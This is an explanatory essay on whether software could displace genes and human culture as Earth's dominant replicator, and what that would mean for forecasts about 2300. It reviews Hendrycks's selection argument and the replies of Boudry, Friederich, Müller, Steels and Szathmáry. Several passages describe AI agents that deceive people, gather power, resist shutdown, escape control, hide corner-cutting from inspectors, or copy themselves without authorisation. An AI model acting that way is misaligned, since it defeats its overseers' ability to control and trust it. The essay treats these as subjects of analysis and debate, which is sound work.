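# Forecasting Humanity's Long-Run Future When Software May Become the Dominant Replicator

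## What a replicator is and what a long-run forecast claims

Long-run forecasts predict what human civilisation will be like centuries from now, including its population, wealth and institutions. Forecasters usually assume that humans, with their genes and culture, will still be the main thing shaping the planet. Some writers think this assumption is false because they expect software that copies itself and evolves to take over that role. If they are right, much of the work on the next few centuries may concern a world that will never exist. How much of that work is affected depends on what it means for a thing to reproduce and on what exactly a forecast about the year 2300 claims.

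### Genes, tunes and natural selection

A replicator is anything that produces copies of itself, with or without outside help, and whose features affect how many copies are made. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he wanted a broader term than "gene" so that the definition would not exclude other things that might do what genes do. He gave replicators three properties: longevity, meaning that they last, if only as copies; fecundity, meaning that they produce many copies; and copying fidelity, meaning that the copies are accurate.

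In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) gives figures for an evening primrose gene that comes in two versions, R and r, which differ in fecundity. A plant that carries both makes equal amounts of R pollen and r pollen, but the r pollen grows more slowly after it lands on a flower, and R pollen achieves 2.7 fertilisations for every one by r pollen. The gene's fidelity is high, because mutations are rare and cells find and repair copying errors. Its longevity is that of the information it carries, the order of the chemical letters. No physical stretch of DNA lasts very long, because a gene loses half its substance each time a cell divides.

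A tune can also be a replicator. English musicians have played "Greensleeves" since the sixteenth century. Its first singers are long dead, but the pattern of notes has survived through memory, print and recordings. Its fecundity depends on how easily people remember it and how many care to learn it. Its fidelity depends on how it is copied. A photocopy of the score preserves the notes exactly, while someone who learns the tune by ear may well lose a bar and add an ornament.

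In Dawkins's account, a primrose plant is not a replicator, because sexual reproduction breaks up its set of genes in every generation and the plant cannot pass on changes to its body. He called organisms "vehicles", which replicators produce and which help the replicators multiply.

Evolution takes more than copying. Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, in perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Individuals must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect, so that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change, sometimes very fast. Lewontin calculates that if nothing opposed the advantage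 of pollen carrying the R form of a gene, the frequency of the r form would fall to a tenth of its starting value in 2.3 generations. He infers that biologists should rarely find a gene with such a lopsided effect in nature, except where selection on whole plants opposes it.

The three conditions do not require genes. Offspring may resemble their parents through chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture, and Lewontin says it makes no difference which. Even bare molecules can meet the conditions. He cites experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which multiplied in a test tube containing little more than raw materials and a copying enzyme. In the plain mixture, the original RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, to which the mutant was resistant, the original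 took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. In 41 minutes of unchecked growth with this inhibitor, the original would double ten times and the mutant about twenty, so the amount of mutant RNA relative to the original would increase more than a thousandfold.

Natural selection can occur without rivals fighting or running short of food. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one strain divides faster than the other. The slower strain keeps growing in absolute numbers while its share falls towards zero. One replicator can therefore "displace" another without a struggle, although the word suggests one.

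According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), the same logic seems to apply to any system with the three features, including computer programs. Taylor, Dorin and Korb trace attempts to evolve things inside computers back to the 1940s and 1950s, but caution that many of these programs produce a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. So a system that meets Lewontin's conditions will evolve to some extent, but apparently won't necessarily keep producing new things.

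### The dispute over memes

Dawkins proposed a second replicator, the meme, which is a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that passes from one mind to another by imitation. If memes are true replicators, the Earth has already acquired one new replicator since life began, and another would have a precedent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports that, apart from memeticists, few researchers in the field are committed to the widespread existence of cultural replicators.

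One difficulty is deciding what the unit is. With "Greensleeves" it might be the whole song, the melody without the words, the opening phrase, or the underlying chord pattern, which other songs share. A second difficulty is that people rebuild what they learn. A listener recognises the tune, works out how it ought to go and plays a version that suits her instrument, if she chooses to play it at all. Nothing in the copying of DNA corresponds to that choice. Culture also changes through what people keep using, not only through what they pass on, so a count of copies alone would miss part of the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a home cook who learns many recipes over the years but keeps making only a few.

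Fracchia and Lewontin, in a 1999 paper that the same entry discusses, went further and denied that culture has any counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. They objected that an evolutionary scheme leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain why cultures change. Lewontin had expressly allowed for cultural inheritance in 1970, but the two positions are consistent. His three conditions state only what follows if a population has heritable differences in fitness, and they leave open whether a culture is such a population.

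One of the weaker objections to the meme is that its boundaries are fuzzy. That alone does not discredit the concept, because genes have fuzzy boundaries too. *Insisting too much on the genetic analogy* (Gil-White, 2008) quotes Hull's remark that memes are not in the least like genes, "given an incredibly simplistic notion of genes". Hull's criticism is fair, since Dawkins set no fixed length for a gene and counted any portion of a chromosome that might last enough generations for selection to act on it.

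The weaker part of the case for memes is the claim that any Darwinian process requires replicators, which is one of the claims Gil-White criticizes. Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents, but the resemblance can be much looser than a copy. Stone tools could evolve by selection if better designs spread and later tools resembled earlier ones, even if no idea in a toolmaker's head was copied the way a gene is. There is probably no single answer to how closely culture resembles genetics. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, points out that cultural cases vary greatly in how closely they approximate the genetic situation, which he regards as a serious blow to hopes of a unified Darwinian theory of culture. The photocopied score, for example, is much more like a gene than a regional style of fiddle playing is.

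Forecasters don't need to settle whether memes exist. Humans survive and reproduce partly through know-how that they learn from one another and improve over generations, so culture shapes the world alongside genes whatever its units turn out to be. The question matters mainly to people who want to cite culture as an earlier case of a new replicator arriving.

### Four kinds of statement about the year 2300

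A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. An example is "If ten billion people are alive in 2100, and the number falls by half a per cent a year from then on, about 3.7 billion will be alive in 2300." This is arithmetic, so no census in 2300 could refute it. The author isn't claiming that the population will shrink at that rate, though readers tend to assume so.

An unconditional forecast makes a claim about what will happen, such as "There is a 60 per cent chance that fewer than four billion people will be alive in 2300." It is the most ambitious kind of claim about a distant year because the probability has to account for every path the world might take by then, including war, plague, a return to large families or the arrival of a new replicator.

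A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event does or does not happen. An example is "If software has not displaced genes and human culture by 2300, there is an 80 per cent chance that fewer than four billion people will be alive in that year." A projection also starts with an "if", but its assumptions fully determine the answer. The condition in this forecast settles only one thing, and the forecaster must still judge everything else, including birth rates.

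Simple probability connects the 60 per cent and the 80 per cent. Suppose the forecaster thinks displacement by 2300 is as likely as not. Worlds without it then contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to her overall figure. To reach 0.60, she must also believe that, in a world where software has taken over, the chance of fewer than four billion people is 40 per cent, which contributes the other 0.20. If she has no idea what such a world would be like, that chance could be anything from zero to one, and she can say only that the overall probability lies between 40 and 90 per cent. If she had put displacement at one in ten, the range would have been 72 to 82 per cent, which is still quite informative. Her ignorance about life after displacement widens the range in proportion to the probability of displacement.

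Far-future reasoning works from general constraints, such as competition and physical limits, to a distant state of the world without tracing the path that leads there. An example is the forecast that whatever is most numerous in 2300 will have features that helped it to multiply. The usual alternative is trajectory analysis, which extends measured trends, such as fertility or economic output, forward from the present. Far-future reasoning can produce conditional or unconditional forecasts. The forecast about 2300 implicitly assumes that no world government will have full control over what may multiply, since such a government could make it false. It does not assume that people, machines or anything else in particular will be most numerous, but this makes it vague, since it would be equally true of bacteria and wheat.

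### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters can easily make a probability so vague in its consequences that nothing counts against it. The standard protection is a scoring rule, and the best known comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system and predict something other than what they expected. His remedy was to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap, and average the squares over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains, and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier's original formula also adds the matching square for "no rain", which doubles every score, so that his scale runs from 0 to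 2. The version from 0 to 1 is now the usual one for yes-or-no questions.)

Because the score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score only by announcing exactly what she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is p and announces f. Her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when f = p.

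Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19 on his doubled scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30 per cent every time, which would have scored 0.42. Predicting dry weather with certainty every time would have scored 0.60. The comparison shows how the score can distinguish a forecaster with some skill from one with none, although ten forecasts are a small sample.

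A forecast for 2300 can't be tested this way while its author is alive, because the score requires the outcome, which is 274 years away as of 2026. Even then, a single result would not be enough to judge whether 60 per cent was a sensible forecast. On the scale from 0 to 1, it would score 0.16 if the population was under four billion and 0.36 if it was not. Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods, so they could collect many results within months. They also had climate records, so a forecaster without skill could quote the usual frequency of rain. Forecasters of 2300 have no comparable record of many civilisations like ours reaching that stage.

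If software displaces genes and human culture before 2300, the conditional forecast of 80 per cent lapses, and nobody will ever be able to score it. A projection contains no probability to score, so a critic can check only its arithmetic and, as the decades pass, whether its assumptions still match the world. Within a lifetime, people can score older long-range forecasts whose dates have already arrived and hope that what they learn applies to newer ones.

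A reader in the 2020s therefore has to judge a statement about 2300 mostly by the reasons behind it. Many of those reasons come from a past in which genes and human culture were the main replicators. Birth rates, for example, describe human parents, and growth rates have so far described economies of human workers. Some statements based on this evidence may not hold if the main replicator changes.

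## The argument that software will displace genes and human culture

People began to speculate that machines might replace humans as the main replicator soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman writing as Cellarius. By 1872 Butler had worked out much of the present argument. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea from Butler's letter to the 1950s.

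### Machines that breed

Butler noticed that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. This did not alarm him much, because machines would still need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and so would probably treat humans kindly.

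Butler wavered afterwards. In an 1865 letter he described machines as extensions of the human body that make people more capable, but in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he feared that they were closer to parasites. In the novel he also answered the objection that a machine doesn't give birth to another machine of its kind. Many plants need bees to breed, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet plants and colonies reproduce. By that standard, an industry reproduces if its machines, with human help, make the next generation of machines. Butler thought that economics drove the process. People put enormous labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest, so the machines need no plan of their own.

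Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, gave a more exact version of the argument in a talk to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867. He described a machine with a brain of wheels joined by bands. The band between two wheels tightened whenever they moved at the same time, so the machine learned by association. He then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, that these descendants would vary slightly by accident, and that those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Lewontin set out the same three conditions about a century later. Marshall's talk had little influence because nobody published it until 1994.

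In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal extended the idea to space. He imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people and able to build more globes. As the globes multiplied, they would grow different from one another and compete for sunlight and asteroid material until the pressure drove some colony out of the solar system. Bernal also expected people to create artificial life, but only to aid human activity, and he did not think they would let it evolve freely except in experiments.

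These writers were right that selection does not require biological organisms, and Butler's remarks about economics describe the software industry fairly well. But they pictured a large machine, or a society of machines, that could reproduce by doing its own manufacturing, and nobody has built one, as Taylor and Dorin acknowledge. With software, copying the instructions is separate from making the machinery. A computer copies the instructions in seconds, while people still make the computers in very elaborate factories.

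The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that many of the early predictions also mistakenly treated natural selection as a force driving life towards perfection, with intelligent machines as the next stage. Natural selection has no such direction, so anyone making the argument today has to show why software in particular would displace genes and human culture.

### Genetic takeover

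The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith described a possible precedent in *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982). He proposed that the first replicators on Earth were clay crystals, which pass on patterns of defects as they grow and break up. Organic molecules at first only helped the clays to multiply. Some of these molecules later began to replicate themselves, did so better than the clay, and replaced it. Nobody has confirmed this account.

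DNA may have arrived in a similar way. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) describes Forterre's theory that early cells kept their genes in RNA until a DNA virus infected one of them. The virus at first relied on the cell to reproduce. Over many generations, its DNA took over the functions of the RNA genes, which became redundant and disappeared. In both accounts, the new replicator at first depends on the old one and replaces it only when it no longer needs it.

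Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied Cairns-Smith's idea to humans in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that genes had built brains that could carry culture, and culture was now building machines that might continue without genes. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he noted that computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. He extended the trend to predict robots with the brainpower of a reptile in 2000–2010, a mammal in 2010–2020, a primate in 2020–2030 and a human in 2030–2040. He thought the human-level robots would be able to act on instructions as broad as "make more robots", and that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor".

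General-purpose robots did not reach factories and homes when Moravec predicted. Software that handles ordinary language arrived well before any robot that can work reliably in a kitchen, which is roughly the opposite of the order he expected. The order matters for a software takeover because software without capable robots still depends on people to build its computers and keep the power on.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore counts replicators differently, with genes first, memes second, and digital information third once machines copy, vary and select it without human help. Her criterion is more useful than her count because it dates the new replicator's arrival to the point when people are no longer involved. On most accounts, that has not happened yet.

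*Information in the Biosphere* (2016), by Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp, estimates that the world's digital storage in 2014 held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of everyone alive, and that at recent growth rates it could match all the DNA on Earth in little more than a century. These figures count all stored information, whether or not it acts as a replicator. A disk full of security-camera footage contains plenty of information, hardly any of which affects how often anyone copies it.

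### The four premises

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and he applies Lewontin's conditions to AI. Widened to software in general, the argument goes:

1. People copy software, and the copies vary.
2. People and firms keep the versions that perform best.
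3. Copying software is fast and cheap.
4. Replicators that multiply faster come to control resources.

If all this is true and remains so, digital replicators should eventually displace genes and human culture as the main influence on what the world becomes.

Hendrycks also claims that the winners will be selfish. In his illustration, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and competitors copy it. Over time, agents that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown become the most widespread. In Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, he extends the competition from companies to nations.

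Whether software will displace genes and human culture is a separate question from whether it will be selfish. Software might become dominant without any drive to do so, and selfish software might never become more than a nuisance.

### How long a takeover would take

The economist Tyler Cowen asked in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics have so many formal models.

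The simplest model has one parameter, s, the constant yearly rate by which a new type's growth exceeds the old type's. After t years, the ratio of new to old is multiplied by e^(st). For the new type to go from one in a million to half the population, that ratio has to rise by a factor of about a million, which takes ln(1,000,000)/s, or about 13.8/s years. Going from half to 99 per cent takes another ln(99)/s, or about 4.6/s years.

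| Growth advantage per year | Years from one in a million to half | Years to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,380 | 1,840 |
| 5% | 276 | 368 |
| 20% | 69 | 92 |
| 100% | 14 | 18 |

(The formula compounds continuously. If the ratio of new to old merely doubled once a year, reaching half would take 20 years rather than 14.)

How long a new type takes to become the majority depends far more on its growth advantage than on its starting share. A type that starts at one in a thousand still needs half as long as one that starts at one in a million, even though it is a thousand times more common. To become the majority by 2300, a type that starts at one in a million needs a growth advantage of about 5 per cent a year.

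The model assumes that the advantage lasts. An advantage of 100 per cent for 14 years means a millionfold change in relative numbers, and most things that grow that fast run short of something they need before then. The model also assumes that the two types compete for the same thing, which is plausible for two chatbots but much less clear for a chatbot and a family.

Hendrycks emphasizes the number of generations. He suggests that if AI systems developed their own successors, changes might come hundreds or thousands of times an hour. With a 1 per cent advantage per generation, a new type needs about 1,380 generations to make up half the population. That would take humans about 35,000 years at 25 years a generation, and software less than an hour and a half at a thousand generations an hour.

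### Copying, variation and speed

People copy software, but it varies for different reasons than living things do. In living things, variation begins with copying errors, which affect about one DNA letter in 100,000 before repair, according to Boudry and Friederich. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so variation between AI systems comes mainly from training and from people who change them on purpose. Boudry and Friederich fairly criticize Hendrycks for not saying which source of variation he expects to dominate.

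AI systems also inherit features from more than one lineage. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, lists three ways AI systems retain features: people copy a model, people modify it or reuse its design and data, or one AI system learns by imitating another. Companies routinely borrow from competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when improvements move between lineages like this, or when engineers make a large change instead of a small adjustment.

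The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that evolving AI could inherit what its predecessors had learned and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. These departures from textbook Darwinism make biological evolution a worse guide to which traits will appear, but they strengthen the case for rapid change.

How fast software evolves depends on what counts as a generation. Copying a finished model takes little effort, but producing a better one takes a large training run and many engineers. As Boudry and Friederich observe, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Hendrycks's figure of a thousand changes an hour applies to a future in which AI systems run AI development. Even today, a company can replace one model with another on all its computers overnight, but that is little evidence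 of how fast software could displace people.

### Numbers are not control

The claim that faster replicators come to control resources is the weakest of the four. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle account for a good part of that, and their numbers have grown enormously over the past few thousand years. They use a great deal of land but don't control it. Software could likewise run in trillions of copies without controlling the resources it uses.

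Cattle differ from a successor in who does the reproducing. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things that reproduce only with the help of outside machinery. A virus is one, because it needs a cell's copying apparatus. Software is another, and its scaffold includes chip factories, power stations, data centres and the people who run them.

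Replicators that depend on an outside scaffold can still evolve. Flu viruses, for example, need host cells to reproduce but evolve fast enough that vaccines are updated each year. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside structures and cultural practices can supply the heritable differences that selection acts on, and that AI devices could reproduce by passing algorithms to new devices. But whoever controls the scaffold can block reproduction. Among the early writers whom Taylor and Dorin survey, only Karel Čapek made much of this. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots besiege the factory that makes them, and the humans inside can bargain only with the written formula needed to make more robots.

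Hendrycks answers that people will give the veto away. In his scenario, a company first checks everything its AI does. After months without needing to correct it, the company stops checking to save money. It then gives the system vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose out to competitors that do. On this account, software gains control because competition pushes people to delegate decisions to it, and how fast it multiplies matters only indirectly.

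### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that we can infer from this what AI systems will be like, because the conditions can hold whether nature or a human breeder does the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in the same position as domesticated animals, which biologists usually define as animals whose reproduction humans control. People have bred many breeds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attack people are often killed or at least kept from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce, yet the result of this selection is nearly the opposite of selfishness. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to try to weed out any that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

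Hendrycks anticipated part of this, but he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it strongly affects which traits spread. In the model above, a breeder can make s negative for any trait she can see and dislikes.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge limits to their objection. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies will want AI systems that kill. They also expect roughly what Hendrycks expects if AI systems "go feral", their term for escaping human control and competing for computing time and money, with variation, over many generations.

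Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. These examples show that competition can select for safety, but they are less reassuring about AI, because an air crash is public, sudden and easy to blame on someone, while a gradual loss of control over business decisions might be none of these. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand much less of its inner workings, although they think neither fact would favour selfish drives.

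### Selection for traits nobody wants

The main replies came in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral, and Boudry welcomes the agreement in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He and the three researchers disagree about how reassuring the breeder scenario is.

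Müller and his co-authors object that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not affect the farmer's ability to control the animal, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that let humans control animals in the first place. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades without finding them harder to control. This reply is weak because a chess program can only play chess, while companies now want systems that can act in many domains. Boudry and Friederich themselves also expect strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation.

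A more serious difficulty is that AI has many breeders. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that uses the firm's model may select for whatever keeps people watching, and a criminal may select for whatever gets past filters. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of separate breeders, and that varied criteria make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one nasty type. If a company breeds an addictive product, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit rather than from blind evolution, as it does with cigarettes.

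That seems correct, but Boudry and Friederich concede a lot when they grant that competition between companies can produce outcomes that none of them intended. Each company might prefer that everyone keep humans in charge of important decisions, but might still hand those decisions to AI because its rivals have. This could happen without anyone breeding AI systems for that result or any AI system wanting it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. On that definition, an AI system is selfish if it helps people build more capable but less comprehensible systems. This is a strange use of the word, and Boudry is right to resist it as a description of motives, but it is a reasonable description of how people might lose influence.

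Breeders can also select only on traits they can see. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a hidden habit of cutting corners adds 2 percentage points to a system's annual growth, and getting caught subtracts 20. If inspectors catch a fraction d of such systems each year, the habit's average net advantage is 2 − 20d percentage points, which is positive if they catch fewer than one in ten.

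However, a type with a 2 per cent advantage takes 690 years to grow from one in a million to half the population, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that Darwinian evolution could produce deception only if the deception built up over many generations without designers ever responding effectively, and they see no good reason to expect that. For the argument by Müller and his co-authors to work, the hidden trait would need a large advantage, or generations would need to become very short.

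Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the point about outward behaviour but observes that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also objects to the trio's appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty should not delay measures against serious harm. This objection doesn't matter for forecasting, because precaution may be a good reason to regulate something unlikely but is not evidence that it will happen.

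The trio also have some direct evidence from tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could make evolution possible. If it did, attempts to eradicate feral software might make it hardier, as antibiotics have done with bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software is much more likely than a catastrophe. It is unclear how anyone would recognise the change from breeding to ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable criteria that regulators could apply to a whole deployment, not just to a model.

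### Merger instead of takeover

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe the danger as a new "major transition in evolution". The term comes from earlier work by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith on the few times that the way life passes on information changed fundamentally. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such changes in nearly four billion years.

Szathmáry warns that AI may replace humans or at least dominate them, but many earlier transitions were mergers. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, were once free-living microbes. Turney recounts that they ended up inside other cells, exchanged energy for proteins, and lost some of their genes to the host, after which neither partner could easily leave. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg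 that humans and AI might likewise come to function as a single evolutionary individual, though they admit this is speculative. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp also allowed for a merger, as did Butler in his 1865 letter.

A merger of humans and software would make the transition hard to date. If children inherited an AI system along with their genes, and families with better systems did better, neither replicator would have displaced the other. Forecasts of human population might still make sense in such a world, but forecasts of wages or schooling based on twentieth-century data probably would not.

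Boudry and Friederich conclude by suggesting that natural selection itself is coming to an end. They point out that humans already direct the breeding of many other species, and argue that an AI far more intelligent than humans would be unlikely to leave its successors to blind evolution when it could design them itself. This is a reasonable objection to the title of Hendrycks's paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", but it does little to weaken the forecast of displacement, because genes and human culture would no longer mainly determine a future that such an AI designed.

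## The view that forecasts should stop at the transition

Some writers are willing to forecast the years before a possible software takeover, but treat any claim about the world afterwards as worthless, however carefully it was worked out. They think forecasts get gradually worse with distance until the transition and then fail completely. This is a much stronger claim than that the year 2300 is hard to foresee.

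### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to prophesy what comes next. He had the main arguments by 1935, according to the blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but at that stage he thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it. The core of the refutation is short:

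1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper regarded the second statement as the decisive one. His brief defence of it, which Masrani quotes with approval in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper also published a longer proof in 1982, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would have to work out the result to predict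 it, and then the result would no longer lie in the future.

The mention of calculating machines matters because better forecasting software would not solve the problem if software does the research. The software would then have to predict its own discoveries, and it would be no more able to do so than Popper's human scientist.

Popper applied the argument to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and he allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Some readers have taken the argument more broadly, as a ban on every kind of long-range forecast. The journalist Samuel Brittan, whom Routledge quotes on its page for the book, wrote in 2005 that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

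That qualification makes the argument stronger after the transition than before it. Demographers have always been able to assume that a pregnancy lasts about nine months and that a child needs many years of care, because no discovery has changed either fact much. Software that did research faster than people, and could redesign bodies and minds, might change both. Many things that forecasters now treat as fixed would then depend on what people or software discover.

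But Popper gives no reason to stop forecasting at the transition in particular. His argument applies to 2040 as well as to 2300, and to the transition itself, which depends on future discoveries in AI. Anyone who fully accepts it should be as reluctant to predict a software takeover as to predict what would follow one.

### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge offered a reason to stop forecasts at the transition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce intelligence greater than human in a computer or a large network, through close links between people and machines, or by improving the human brain. He called this event the Singularity and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before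 2005 or after 2030.

Part of Vinge's argument is that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can try things out, while people try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in making more intelligent minds. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

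Incomprehensible minds would be a more serious problem for forecasters than rapid change, which they could handle by moving the same events to earlier dates. People predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they know from experience what money, status and children mean to people. They could not do this with a mind they cannot imagine having. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon.

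Vinge himself speculated about what would follow the transition. In the same essay he suggested that machines of roughly human ability would still be useful as components of larger minds, and he considered how such minds might treat people. He later put his point more mildly, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with him on an email list for technology enthusiasts. He now wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, and that he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes will come when we get superhumans. That was a little unfair, but if the later world is only less understandable, rather than unknowable, there is still room to forecast it.

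In the same debate, Hal Finney attacked a common analogy used to support the wall, that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. He pointed out that insects cope with people fairly well. A butterfly that flees every large animal behaves as if it had predicted the one thing about humans that matters to it, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have benefited from living with us. People might likewise get a few simple things right about superhuman minds.

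The examples are less comforting than Finney suggests, because they include only survivors. Natural selection also had millions of years to adapt butterflies to living among large animals, but the first cockroaches to encounter poisoned bait had no instinct to avoid it.

 

### Sumner's event horizon

An economist's version of the argument does not need minds that nobody can understand. Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, borrows the name for the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. He considers three scenarios:

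- AI progress slows dramatically, for some reason that is hard to specify.
- Superintelligence proves impossible in the medium term, but people build billions of robots with human-level intelligence, which do almost all the jobs.
- Someone creates superintelligence, and the world moves in a direction that Sumner cannot imagine.

Forecasts of fertility already fail in the robot scenario. Most people would live like billionaires and few would need to work. They might have so much entertainment that they would have even fewer children than people do now. Or robots might make raising children cheap and pleasant, and people without jobs might find meaning in large families. Sumner has no idea whether fertility would rise or fall. The evidence that links wealth to small families comes from parents who had to earn a living and look after their own children, and it may not apply to parents who do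 neither.

Even leaving AI aside, Sumner distrusted these forecasts. In a 2023 post for Econlib, an economics website, he noted that most demographers had failed to predict the sharp fall in birth rates over the previous five years, and asked why anyone would take their long-term forecasts seriously.

Sumner's argument is convincing about fertility but weaker about prediction in general, because his robot scenario contains predictions of its own. He expects enormous output per person, and he expects oceanfront homes to stay exclusive, presumably because robots can't make much more coastline. So he apparently thinks we can predict something about house prices in this world, even if we can't predict fertility.

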